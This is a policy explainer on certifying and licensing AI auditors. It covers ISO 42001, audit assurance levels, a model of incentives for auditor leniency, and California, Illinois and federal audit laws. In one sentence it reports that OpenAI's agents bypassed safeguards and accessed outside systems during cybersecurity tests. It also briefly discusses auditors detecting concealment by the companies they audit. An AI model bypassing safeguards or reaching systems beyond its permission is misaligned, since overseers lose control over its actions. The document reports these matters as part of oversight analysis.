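# Government incentives for certified AI verification: licensing evaluators, purchasing rules and access to proprietary models for public research bodies

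## What certified AI verification is, and why firms may not buy it unprompted

In certified AI verification, an independent body checks an AI system, or the company behind it, and states in writing whether it meets a standard. Similar arrangements have long existed for company accounts, aircraft, food and electrical goods. In AI the practice is new and has mostly been voluntary. Governments that want more of it can license or register evaluators, pay part of the cost, buy only from suppliers that have passed, shield those suppliers from some lawsuits, require checks by law, or secure access to company models for universities and public institutes. Whether any of these measures works depends on how much a check can establish and on what a company stands to gain or lose by undergoing one.

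### The vocabulary, on one example

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced in January 2025 that it held a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work (Anthropic, 2025). Schellman Compliance, a certification firm, issued the certificate. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a private American body, had accredited Schellman. Most of the field's terms refer to some part of this process.

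Schellman carried out a third-party audit, which is a check against stated criteria by a body independent of both the developer and its customers. The criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 concern the organisation. They cover policy, roles, risk controls and continual improvement for all the AI a firm builds, buys or deploys, as Sartoretto (2025) explains in *Pilot-First Pathway to AI Management Systems Accreditation Readiness*, written for Canada's accreditor, the Standards Council of Canada. An auditor checks them by reading documents and records and talking to staff. An evaluation, by contrast, tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether Claude can write working code to exploit a software flaw. Audits may draw on evaluations, but a 42001 certificate does not include a test score for any model.

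ISO, which publishes the ISO 42001 standard but does not certify anyone itself, describes certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system meets specific requirements. An ISO 42001 certificate applies to the holder's management system. It does not certify that a particular model is safe, and it must state that it does not authorise the holder to label products. Each certificate also has a limited scope. The one that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, obtained in November 2024 covers four named AI services. AWS reported a year later that its first follow-up audit had produced no findings.

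Accreditation, one level above certification, is ANAB's formal finding that Schellman is competent to certify. Companies confuse the two terms. Salesforce, for example, announced that it had "achieved ISO 42001 accreditation" for its AI products, when it held a certificate.

The accreditor also needs criteria, and these now come from ISO/IEC 42006. According to ISO (2025), that standard adds AI-specific requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. It appeared in July 2025, six months after Anthropic's announcement, and ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* programme page now lists it among the requirements for certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), the Indian accreditor's checklist for applicant certifiers, reproduces the clauses. A certifier may not advise its certification clients on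 AI management, information security, data protection or risk, nor run their internal audits under another name. Each auditor needs at least four years' full-time experience in IT or data protection, plus at least a year of work on AI. The first audit has two stages, a surveillance audit follows at least once a year, and the client goes through recertification after three years. If a client says source code or raw data is too sensitive to show, the certifier must decide whether it can audit adequately without it, and postpone the audit if it cannot. For a transition period, a lead auditor without experience of three AI management audits may count three information-security audits instead, which suggests that few people have done AI management audits yet.

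No government has authorized any part of this chain. ISO lets each certifier decide whether to seek accreditation, and some operate without it. Jose Costa, whose firm MHM Advisory was the first that Canada accredited for ISO 42001 work, warned in Sartoretto's article about cheap certificates from unaccredited rivals, whose competence and impartiality nobody has checked. His warning is valid even though he has a commercial interest in making it.

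The remaining terms describe what a state could add. Registration would require Schellman to join an official list before offering audits, but need not involve a test of skill. Designation would recognise Schellman as meeting published criteria, while leaving others free to audit. Licensing goes furthest, because Schellman could not lawfully audit without a licence, and the state could revoke it.

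### How much an audit can establish

Two audits can both end in a favourable report but deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this difference, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. Several co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, and so would gain from more demand for them. The scale is still useful because the paper lists what an auditor would miss at each level.

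| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could conclude | What could escape notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to one system, some internal documents | "We found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks" | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; partial view of model internals, safety records, staff interviews | "We reproduced the company's tests, and it followed its own release rule" | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
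| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions, continuous monitoring | "There were no undisclosed training runs above the agreed size" | Compromised monitoring equipment; collusion among several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | "The company complied, even allowing for attempts to cheat" | Wholly new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

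The levels measure confidence in the finding, so an auditor could in principle establish with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor. The important change comes at AAL-3, where an audit can detect deception. At AAL-2 and below, an auditor can catch mistakes and sloppiness but has to assume that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. Brundage and colleagues also hold that at AAL-3 someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

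Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000–600,000 for an AAL-1 engagement, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for AAL-3 and AAL-4. In January 2026 they judged AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become so in the first half of the year. They expected AAL-3 and AAL-4 in 2027 at the earliest, and only with heavy investment. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. A three-week exercise can therefore satisfy a government contract that requires only "independently audited".

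An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not correspond neatly to a level on this scale. Certification covers the organisation's processes, which AAL-1 barely examines, and includes yearly return visits. But the audit objectives in ISO/IEC 42006 all concern the management system and do not include testing for dangerous capabilities. Sartoretto reports that Canada's pilot programme found the standard "intentionally general" and in need of a sector scheme with testable criteria where risks are higher.

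### What companies buy without being made to

Some firms already accept outside checks voluntarily. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI and Anthropic had standing relationships with outside evaluators and government institutes when Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field in December 2025. Google DeepMind also used outsiders, usually without naming them. Practice at Meta, Mistral and xAI varied more, and the researchers knew of no third-party testing of Chinese models before release.

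The checks were also limited. Most evaluators could only send the model queries and read its answers, as any customer can. They rarely had more than a few weeks, and often had only days. The contracts were private and differed each time. Companies later changed their systems without inviting evaluators back. The specialist workforce was estimated at perhaps a few hundred people, and no outside assessment of any frontier company's safety culture was found.

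Firms may not buy certified verification unprompted partly because their customers cannot tell how carefully a model was tested. A hospital choosing between two models, for example, has no practical way to learn how hard each developer looked for dangerous failures. A careless developer can therefore spend less on testing and still make much the same claims as a careful one. Brundage and colleagues describe this as adverse selection, the tendency of a market to drive out quality that buyers cannot observe, and they expect credible audits to correct it by making safety visible. There is a precedent in Underwriters Laboratories, which built a business testing consumer products because enough customers avoided goods without its approval.

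The buyer cannot see the auditor's strictness either, and the company under audit usually picks and pays the auditor. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the certifier signs a contract with the client and must then show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. ISO advises companies to compare several certifiers before choosing, which is sensible but also lets a company look for the most accommodating one. Making the fee independent of the result does not solve the problem, because the auditor still hopes to be hired next year. Before the energy company Enron's accounts proved false, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was earning about $25 million from the audit and $27 million from consulting for Enron. Rules elsewhere treat a client as a possible threat to independence once it supplies 10 or 15% of an auditor's fees. Brundage and colleagues doubt that a specialist firm could stay below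 that threshold, because there are so few frontier developers to audit. They want research into other ways of paying auditors, on which there is little evidence beyond a few studies, such as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### A decision rule

A company's choice can be reduced to a line of arithmetic. Suppose it can apply once, to a strict auditor, and cares only about expected money. It will seek the certificate when

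p·G > F + X + (1 − p)·R

where p is the chance of passing, G the gain from holding the certificate (contracts won, better insurance terms), F the auditor's fee, X the cost of disclosure and delay, and R the cost of failing, such as lost customers or a damaging document in a later lawsuit. The company pays F and X whatever happens. It collects G only if it passes and suffers R only if it fails.

Suppose, with invented figures, that p = 0.8, G = $2 million, F = $0.6 million, X = $0.3 million and R = $4 million. The expected gain is 0.8 × 2 = $1.6 million, and the expected cost is 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 × 4 = $1.7 million. The company therefore declines, although it would probably pass and the certificate is worth more than three times the fee. The one-in-five chance of failure adds $0.8 million to the expected cost, which is more than the fee.

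Small changes would reverse the company's decision. It would apply if a purchasing preference raised G to $2.5 million, which would raise the expected gain to $2.0 million. It would also apply if a $0.2 million subsidy cut the expected cost to $1.5 million.

The rule also suggests why firms have been willing to buy ISO/IEC 42001 certification. NABCB's checklist requires certifiers to keep what they learn confidential, except for information they have told the client in advance they will publish. A company that fails can fix the problem quietly and try again, so R is small. By contrast, a developer such as Safe Superintelligence does not prioritise selling to businesses, so its G may be close to zero, and no plausible discount on the fee would persuade it to seek certification.

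So far the auditor has been strict. Now suppose another auditor passes everyone, for the same fee, and that buyers cannot tell the two certificates apart. With the strict auditor the company can expect p·G − F − X − (1 − p)·R. With the lenient one it gets G − F − X for certain. The difference is

(1 − p)·(G + R)

or $1.2 million on the original figures. The company that turned down the strict audit would take the lenient one at any fee below $1.7 million, nearly three times what the strict auditor charges. Raising G to $2.5 million, the very change that made an honest audit worth buying, pushes the value of leniency up to $1.3 million. The subsidy leaves it at $1.2 million, provided that the government pays whether or not the company passes and whichever auditor it chooses.

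The same sum, G + R, also gives a company a reason to become safer. Under a strict auditor, a company would spend up to a tenth of G + R, or $0.6 million, on work that raises its chance of passing from 0.8 to 0.9, but under the lenient auditor that work is worth nothing. A bigger reward therefore encourages companies to shop around more if a lenient auditor is available, and to improve safety more if not.

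Most of the measures open to governments increase what a developer gains from certification. These include purchasing rules, payments to users who adopt certified systems, and legal protection for developers who pass. Brundage and colleagues favour audit requirements in public purchasing, above all for health and defence, but concede that some developers sell nothing to governments. Grants to auditors or their clients lower what developers pay for an audit. Secure testing facilities and firm confidentiality rules reduce the risk of leaks, and a larger supply of auditors also helps if it shortens the wait. Licensing may raise fees and lengthen the wait, at least at first, because it makes it harder for new auditors to enter the market.

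Letting companies repair faults before anyone publishes them lowers R. In the example, cutting R from $4 million to $3 million is enough to make the company apply, and it reduces the value of leniency to $1 million. But letting companies make repairs first also gives them less reason to get things right the first time.

A legal requirement penalizes companies that go without an audit, and this penalty is added to p·G on the left-hand side. Any penalty above $0.1 million would lead the company in the example to buy an audit. But the requirement also brings in companies that would never have volunteered. A lenient auditor is worth $3 million more than a strict one to a company with an even chance of passing, so the requirement brings in the customers with the most to gain from an easy pass.

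Accreditation, designation, licences that a state can revoke, and removing the company's choice of auditor all serve mainly to determine whether the company gets a strict auditor or a lenient one. Access for public research bodies addresses the same problem from outside the audit. If a university or government institute can also test the model, an undeserved certificate might be exposed, and that risk makes a lenient audit less valuable to both the company and its auditor.

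## California: a register of AI auditors and a state designation for verifiers

On 9 September 2026, California governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws regulating AI auditors. Assembly Bill (AB) 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, sets up a public register of AI auditors and, from 2029, allows only registered auditors to carry out one kind of audit. Senate Bill (SB) 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates the official title of independent verification organization (IVO) for auditors that meet criteria the state will publish. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor. When Newsom signed them, OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents had bypassed safeguards during cybersecurity tests and accessed outside computer systems. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, linked the laws to policymakers' growing unwillingness to let AI companies evaluate themselves.

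### The register

The reach of AB 1405 depends on the term "covered AI audit", which the enacted text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines as an audit of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. California requires the largest frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An audit of whether Anthropic does so is covered, even if Anthropic commissioned it voluntarily. An evaluation of whether Claude can write code to exploit a software flaw is not covered, because it tests the model rather than the company's controls. ISO/IEC 42001 certification is probably not covered either, since its criteria come from an international standard.

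The state's Government Operations Agency must open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. An applicant supplies contact details, a list of the California laws it audits against, any certifications it holds and a description of up to 500 words. It also submits its operating procedure, which must list the standards it applies and give the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate. The applicant may black out trade secrets. The agency publishes all of this alongside a registration number. The annual fee cannot exceed the cost of running the scheme.

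AB 1405 gives registration the legal force of a licence but requires no examination or minimum experience. ISO/IEC 42006, by contrast, requires each auditor to have at least four years' experience in IT or data protection. The agency could make entry harder, because AB 1405 allows it to adopt further standards of competence and conduct.

A registered audit firm must stay independent of its clients. It may not take on a client if it has a financial, business or employment relationship likely to impair its objectivity, though a reasonable audit fee does not count as one. It may not audit anything that it materially designed, built or operated for the client. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the matter under audit. Nobody working on an audit may look for, negotiate or accept a job with the client until the audit is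 over. The act does not limit how much of a firm's income may come from one client.

The auditor must give the client a report on the scope and results of the audit, possible remedies for each deficiency, and whether the company has followed its own safety protocols. The report must also describe any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This requirement is useful because it would let a reader tell a three-week exercise from a thorough audit. But only the client has a right to the report. Nobody has to publish it or file it with the state, so a customer will learn of the gaps only if the company chooses to reveal them.

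Employees of an audit firm may give the Attorney General, the Labor Commissioner or the agency information suggesting that the firm has broken the act, and the firm may not retaliate or use an employment contract to silence them. The provisions do not mention what employees learn about a client, so someone who finds a dangerous flaw at an AI company would have to rely on other laws for protection.

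Members of the public can complain through the agency's website, but the agency does not have to investigate. If it finds a violation, it can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General, after giving the auditor written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem. The act sets no fines and no specific penalty for auditing without registration, and the threat of removal does little to deter firms that never registered.

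Licensed accountants must register, but separate rules then apply to them. They satisfy the independence rules if they comply with California's accountancy law and with the professional code and attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Their audit reports satisfy the act on the same terms, provided that they address the required subject matter. If the agency decides that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures. This arrangement is reasonable because accountancy already has an enforceable code and a board with power over who may practise, and AI auditing has neither. But an accountancy licence is no evidence of skill in examining AI, and professional regulation did not prevent Arthur Andersen's audit failures at Enron.

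### The designation

Under SB 813, any registered auditor will be able to conduct covered audits, and the IVO title will mark some of them as having demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. According to the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for IVO designation, the application requirements and the procedures for withdrawing a designation. There is no deadline for the first designation.

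The agency must consider at least four things about an applicant:

- whether it can assess the risks of an AI system in operation and identify the metrics and methods behind its assessment
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is free of the assessed company's control, with no operational or management dependence on it

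The applicant also has to submit the benchmarks, technologies and methods that it proposes to use.

An IVO may accept payment at reasonable market rates from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. AB 1405 has no such clause, though its general independence rule might have the same effect. The IVO payment rule prevents success fees, but the company still chooses its IVO and decides whether to hire it again.

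When deciding whether to suspend or end a designation, the agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misrepresentations, conflicts of interest that impair independence, poor documentation, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Cybersecurity is included because an IVO may hold sensitive information about several competing developers. Each IVO must also report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the report need not include the results of any assessment.

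The act states that no one has to engage an IVO or undergo a covered audit to develop, deploy or operate AI in California. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney described the framework as voluntary when Newsom signed the act. Commissioning an audit gives a company limited help in court. If someone sues the company over harm from its AI, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The 2025 version of the bill had offered certified developers a presumption against liability.

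### What the Legislature removed

SB 813 was still a more ambitious bill in June 2026. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its members were to come from one larger and one smaller AI business, academia, civil society, labour, the state accountancy board and the Attorney General's office. The commission would have written two tiers of standards. The minimum compliance standard would have established whether an AI system met California law. The advanced safety standard would have established whether the system went substantially further than the law required and achieved demonstrable results. AB 1405 also changed a good deal between 2025 and 2026, becoming stricter in some places and looser in others.

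| Subject | Earlier version | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| **SB 813** (June 2026 draft) | | |
| Who is in charge | A seven-member commission | The Government Operations Agency, with working groups |
| What the state publishes | Two tiers of standards for AI systems, and criteria for IVOs | Criteria for IVOs |
| What an IVO assesses | Whether a system substantially exceeds the legal minimum | The risks of a system, by methods the IVO proposes |
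| **AB 1405** (2025 version) | | |
| Start of compulsory registration | January 2027 | January 2029 |
| Audits covered | Those that a state statute requires | Any audit of controls needed to comply with state law |
| Taking a job with the client | Barred for 12 months after the audit | Barred only during the audit |
| Having worked for the client in the past 12 months | Barred | Barred only if the job involved the matter under audit |
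| Auditing one's own work | No specific rule | Barred |
| Client confidentiality | A closed list of permitted disclosures | No specific rule |

Dropping the advanced standard changes what an IVO's approval would mean. Under the June draft, two IVOs examining the same model would have used the same public criteria, including whether its level of risk was appropriate given its purpose, its foreseeable misuse and the people it affected. Under the act, each IVO proposes its own methods and the agency decides whether the IVO is competent. The working groups may still identify common standards, and the agency may add them to its criteria. Unless it does, a company can choose the IVO whose methods its model is most likely to pass.

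The California Chamber of Commerce had objected that no seven people could have the expertise to evaluate standards for health care, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also complained that the bill left unclear whether the commission's standards would go through public comment and judicial review. The committee's staff suggested working groups as one remedy, and the act requires them, with engineers from competing AI companies and AI safety experts among the members. This largely answers the objection about expertise, but it leaves nobody with a duty to decide what level of safety is sufficient.

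The shorter employment ban is harder to judge. An auditor can now start work at the client the day after the audit ends, provided that they did not discuss the job during the audit. The field has perhaps a few hundred specialists, and a year's ban would discourage some of them from becoming auditors, because many of their obvious employers are the companies under audit. But an auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient that will not appear in any contract or funding disclosure.

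### Where the demand for audits will come from

In July 2026, the Assembly committee's staff found that California had never enacted a requirement for an independent audit of an AI system or model. Several bills had contained one. A draft of SB 53, the 2025 law on frontier developers, would have required large developers to hire an auditor every year and send the results to the Attorney General, but the final law omitted this requirement. Legislators removed the audit clause from SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, before it passed. One version of AB 1064, another chatbot bill, also included audits, but Newsom vetoed the bill.

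That run ended on 10 September 2026, one day after Newsom signed the two auditor laws. Under SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, companies that operate companion chatbots must undergo independent child safety audits, the one kind of AI audit California now requires. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the law (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

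*SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) defines a child safety audit in almost the same words as AB 1405 uses for a covered audit. The lead auditor must certify the results under penalty of perjury, a harsher sanction than any in AB 1405. Most of the law's duties apply only to operators that let children use their chatbots, so a company could probably avoid the audit by excluding children.

It is less clear whether the register will cover these audits. AB 1405 exempts any audit required by a statute "operative prior to the effective dates of this chapter", but does not define those dates. The main duties in SB 1119 begin in July 2027, eighteen months before registration becomes compulsory in January 2029. If the effective dates include January 2029, the only AI audits that California requires could stay outside the register permanently. If the clause refers to January 2027, when laws signed in 2026 normally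 take effect, the auditors will have to register from 2029. The agency or a court may have to decide which reading is correct.

SB 1119 also lost much of its public reporting. Originally, auditors would have sent every report to the Attorney General within 90 days, and the Attorney General would have published an annual account from 2028. In the final law, the Attorney General can obtain a report only on request and for cause, and must keep it confidential (bill versions collected by CalMatters, 2026). No official will therefore routinely compare reports from different auditors, which would be the easiest way to notice an auditor that passes everyone.

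A parallel bill, AB 2023, came closer to true licensing. According to GovBuddy's *AB 2023*, only an auditor certified by the Attorney General could have carried out the bill's child safety audits. The Assembly passed the bill 66 to 8 in May 2026, and a Senate committee approved it 6 to 1 on 13 August. It does not appear to have become law, since LegiScan's *CA AB2023* (2026) lists no later vote and gives an amended bill as the latest text.

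Companies that do not offer chatbots to children will buy audits under California law only if they see an advantage in it. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) notes that Illinois has passed a law requiring annual audits of large frontier developers. An IVO title might help an auditor win that work. California's purchasing order for AI vendors might also add to demand for audits.

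The decision rule in the previous section shows how SB 813 would affect other companies. The company in that example was $100,000 short of finding a certificate worth applying for. If the IVO title and the clause on lawsuits made a pass worth a little over $125,000 more, the company would apply, because its 80% chance of passing would make the expected gain just over $100,000. But the audit could also produce a document that a plaintiff could use against the company. If that raised the cost of failing by $500,000, the 20% chance of failure would add $100,000 in expected costs and cancel the benefit. The clause therefore benefits companies that are confident of passing but gives those with doubts about their own systems a new reason not to apply.

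### The case for and against licensing evaluators

The argument for licensing is that customers cannot judge auditors themselves. A state can examine auditors once on behalf of every customer and exclude those who turn out to be careless or dishonest.

Fathom, an advocacy group, sponsored SB 813 with this kind of division of labour in mind, and other supporters explained the reasoning. The Alliance for Secure AI told the Assembly committee that there were no reliable standards for who is qualified to test advanced AI. It also warned that technical requirements written into a statute could be obsolete before they took effect, so it preferred to let experts keep them up to date. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, supported the two bills as complementary, arguing that the state should set outcomes such as safety and privacy and that qualified experts should verify whether AI systems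 achieve them. That argument fits the June draft better than the final law, which no longer requires the state to set any outcomes.

Anthropic would go further than California has. A framework it published in June 2026, reproduced in the committee's analysis, recommends exploring a licensing system for evaluators. The framework also includes measures that neither California law provides: compulsory evaluation, access to unredacted risk reports and the developer's most capable models, a right for evaluators to publish their conclusions, and government or pooled funding so that they do not depend on any one developer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the regime he wanted to aviation regulation, in which authorities can ground unsafe aircraft. Anthropic would have to pay for and pass such tests, which makes its support somewhat more credible, although a large company can afford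 them more easily than a small rival.

Whether the power to strike off an auditor has much effect depends on how likely the auditor is to get caught. In the earlier example, a company would pay up to $1.2 million more for a certain pass than for an honest audit. Call q the chance that selling such a pass leads to removal from the register, and V the profit that the auditor would then lose. The threat outweighs the largest possible bribe, in effect, only if

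q·V > $1.2 million

If V is $5 million, again an invented figure, q has to exceed 24%. Under AB 1405 it will probably be far lower, because the agency does not receive audit reports or inspect samples of auditors' work, and a client that has paid for a lenient audit has no reason to complain. An employee of the auditor might complain, so the whistleblower clause is one of the more important parts of the act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that TechNet, a trade association of technology companies, and its allies called the clause unnecessary because existing law already protected employees. Even if they are right, duplicating that protection would do little harm. Requiring auditors to file their reports with the state would raise q more than the clause does.

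Most of the opposition came from industry groups, which mainly objected that the state was acting too early. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed AB 1405 in a letter to the Senate Appropriations Committee. It had already told legislators that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, rules of professional conduct and sufficient resources, and that they should consider impact assessments instead. According to a summary by Citizen Portal, the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" at a hearing and warned that a register without clear standards would lead to inconsistent audits and distrust.

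The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) replied that companies' testing of their own systems was no better regulated. It also pointed to New York City, where a 2021 law requiring audits of automated hiring tools had led to a number of new auditing firms. The example shows that demand can create auditors quickly, but it is weaker evidence that they will be good. Auditing a hiring tool for bias is also a much narrower task than auditing a frontier developer. The committee also cited a survey from KPMG, which sells audits, in which 91% of business leaders rated regular audits the most effective way to ensure ethical AI.

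The industry position is somewhat circular. In a joint letter against AB 1405, the Chamber, TechNet and two other associations argued that auditors should be certified professionals with binding standards, a duty of confidentiality and legal consequences for misconduct. The committee's staff concluded in 2026 that the lack of such a framework was the main obstacle to requiring audits, and so a reason to build one. The industry could still consistently object that international standards bodies should finish their work before any state gives auditors official status. California has partly accommodated this objection by waiting until 2028 and 2029. AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available". This avoids writing bad standards into law, but the duty has no effect where no standards exist. The final act also omits the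 detailed confidentiality rules of the 2025 version, so companies will have to protect their secrets by contract.

TechNet also objected that a Californian definition of what "substantially exceeds" compliance would add to a patchwork of incompatible best practices, citing an IVO proposal in Ohio and a pilot programme in Connecticut. The final version of SB 813 omits that definition. It also tells the agency, where practicable, to align its criteria with existing audit standards and to accept reports that a company has prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported the Business Software Alliance's complaint that the laws would nonetheless create a California-specific regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws but urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" national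 requirements. Its support committed it to little, since neither law requires it to undergo an audit. National rules would remove most of the conflict, but until they exist, an auditor working in several states may need several registrations.

Licensing can also keep capable people out. The paperwork under AB 1405 is light and the fee is limited to covering costs, so the direct burden on a small firm should be modest. The wording of the ban is more worrying because it applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, paid or unpaid. Read literally, it could cover a university team that examines a company's compliance with state law, or even a company's own internal auditors, who could never meet the independence rules. The act defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party, which suggests a narrower meaning, and the agency could confirm this by regulation.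 If the agency later adds a demanding test of competence, the barrier will rise, and licensed accountants may be exempt from part of it.

The last risk is false assurance. Both laws require the agency to publish disclaimers, and the one for the register must make clear that California does not recommend or endorse the auditors on it. But AB 1405 also requires every registered auditor to display its registration number prominently on all advertising for covered audits. Customers who see a state-issued number may reasonably assume that the state has checked the auditor's competence, although the act as it stands lets auditors register without such a check.

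## Illinois and the US Congress: audits required by law

Illinois's SB 315 requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2028, but the auditor does not need a licence. California, by contrast, has given AI auditors two kinds of official status but very little work. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* records votes for the Illinois bill of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide for developers, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes Illinois as the first state to require outside safety audits of frontier models. Bills in Congress would both require audits and license the auditors.

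### Illinois: an audit without a licence

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies its audit requirement to developers that meet two thresholds. The developer must have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning, and it and its affiliates must together have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A developer with almost no revenue is therefore exempt, even if it spends billions and however capable its models are. Safe Superintelligence may be exempt for this reason.

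The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks. A framework sets out how the developer manages catastrophic risk, the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The developer must publish its framework and follow it. It must also report on each new model, send the state regular summaries of the risks from its own internal use of its models, and avoid materially false statements about any of this. But the developer chooses its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so an auditor could truthfully report full compliance even if the framework is too weak to prevent much harm.

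The auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are understandable, since a leak could help an attacker, but they may leave the auditor with little evidence of its own if someone later challenges its findings. The act does not mention access to staff or to the models themselves. The auditor's conclusion resembles one at AAL-2 on the scale that Brundage and colleagues proposed, but the guaranteed access is closer to AAL-1.

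The auditor's report must cover:

- whether the developer has substantially complied, with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff real authority over safety
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information reviewed
- the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they had and how the auditor managed them

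The lead auditor signs the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify what it removed. This is a large improvement on California's register, under which only the client has a right to the report. However, officials who ask for the report also get a redacted version, so they may be unable to tell whether the developer has hidden an embarrassing finding. The act requires them to review reports of safety incidents but not audit reports.

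A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit costs less than the maximum first fine, and that a year of AAL-3 costs several times as much as the fine. A company that cared only about money would therefore buy the cheapest audit that satisfied the act. For a company with $20 billion in sales, a $3 million fine is only 0.015% of revenue, so bad publicity will probably deter it more.

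SB 315 also makes a lenient auditor more valuable to a developer. In the first section's example, a guaranteed pass was worth $1.2 million more to the company than an honest audit. If an unfavourable report could also lead to a $1 million fine for breaking its framework, the 20% chance of failure raises that figure to $1.4 million. The act does little to counter this incentive. It bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, forbids fees that depend on the result, and requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in frontier safety. But the developer chooses the auditor, no official vets the choice beforehand, and the act sets no penalty for an auditor that does poor work.

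### Congress: licences as well as customers

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have tried to fill this gap. They circulated the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft in June 2026, then introduced its frontier AI provisions as the FRONTIER Act in July. Both texts use California's term, IVO, for a licensed auditor. The federal provisions described below come from the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, published by Obernolte's office, and the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The exception is the draft's twice-yearly schedule, which comes from *A View from DC*, a column by the IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

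| | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Developers covered** | Over $500 million revenue in a year | Over $500 million revenue | Lower tier: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending in 36 months. Upper tier: over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
| **Who licenses auditors** | Nobody | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce, for upper-tier assessments only |
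| **What auditors judge** | Compliance | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate | Compliance in both tiers; adequacy in the upper tier |
| **Frequency** | Yearly | Twice a year | Yearly compliance audit; adequacy assessment at least every six months |
| **Immunity for auditors** | None | Yes | Yes, for licensed auditors, with a narrow exception |
| **Public money** | Fees from developers | $100 million a year for CAISI in 2027–2029, plus fees | No appropriation; fees cover developer registration |
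| **State laws on the same subject** | Not applicable | Overridden for three years | Overridden with no end date |

The July text applies the Illinois model to its lower tier. Developers in that tier hire an auditor, who does not need a license, once a year under rules that mostly repeat SB 315 word for word. Developers in the upper tier need both this audit and a licensed assessment.

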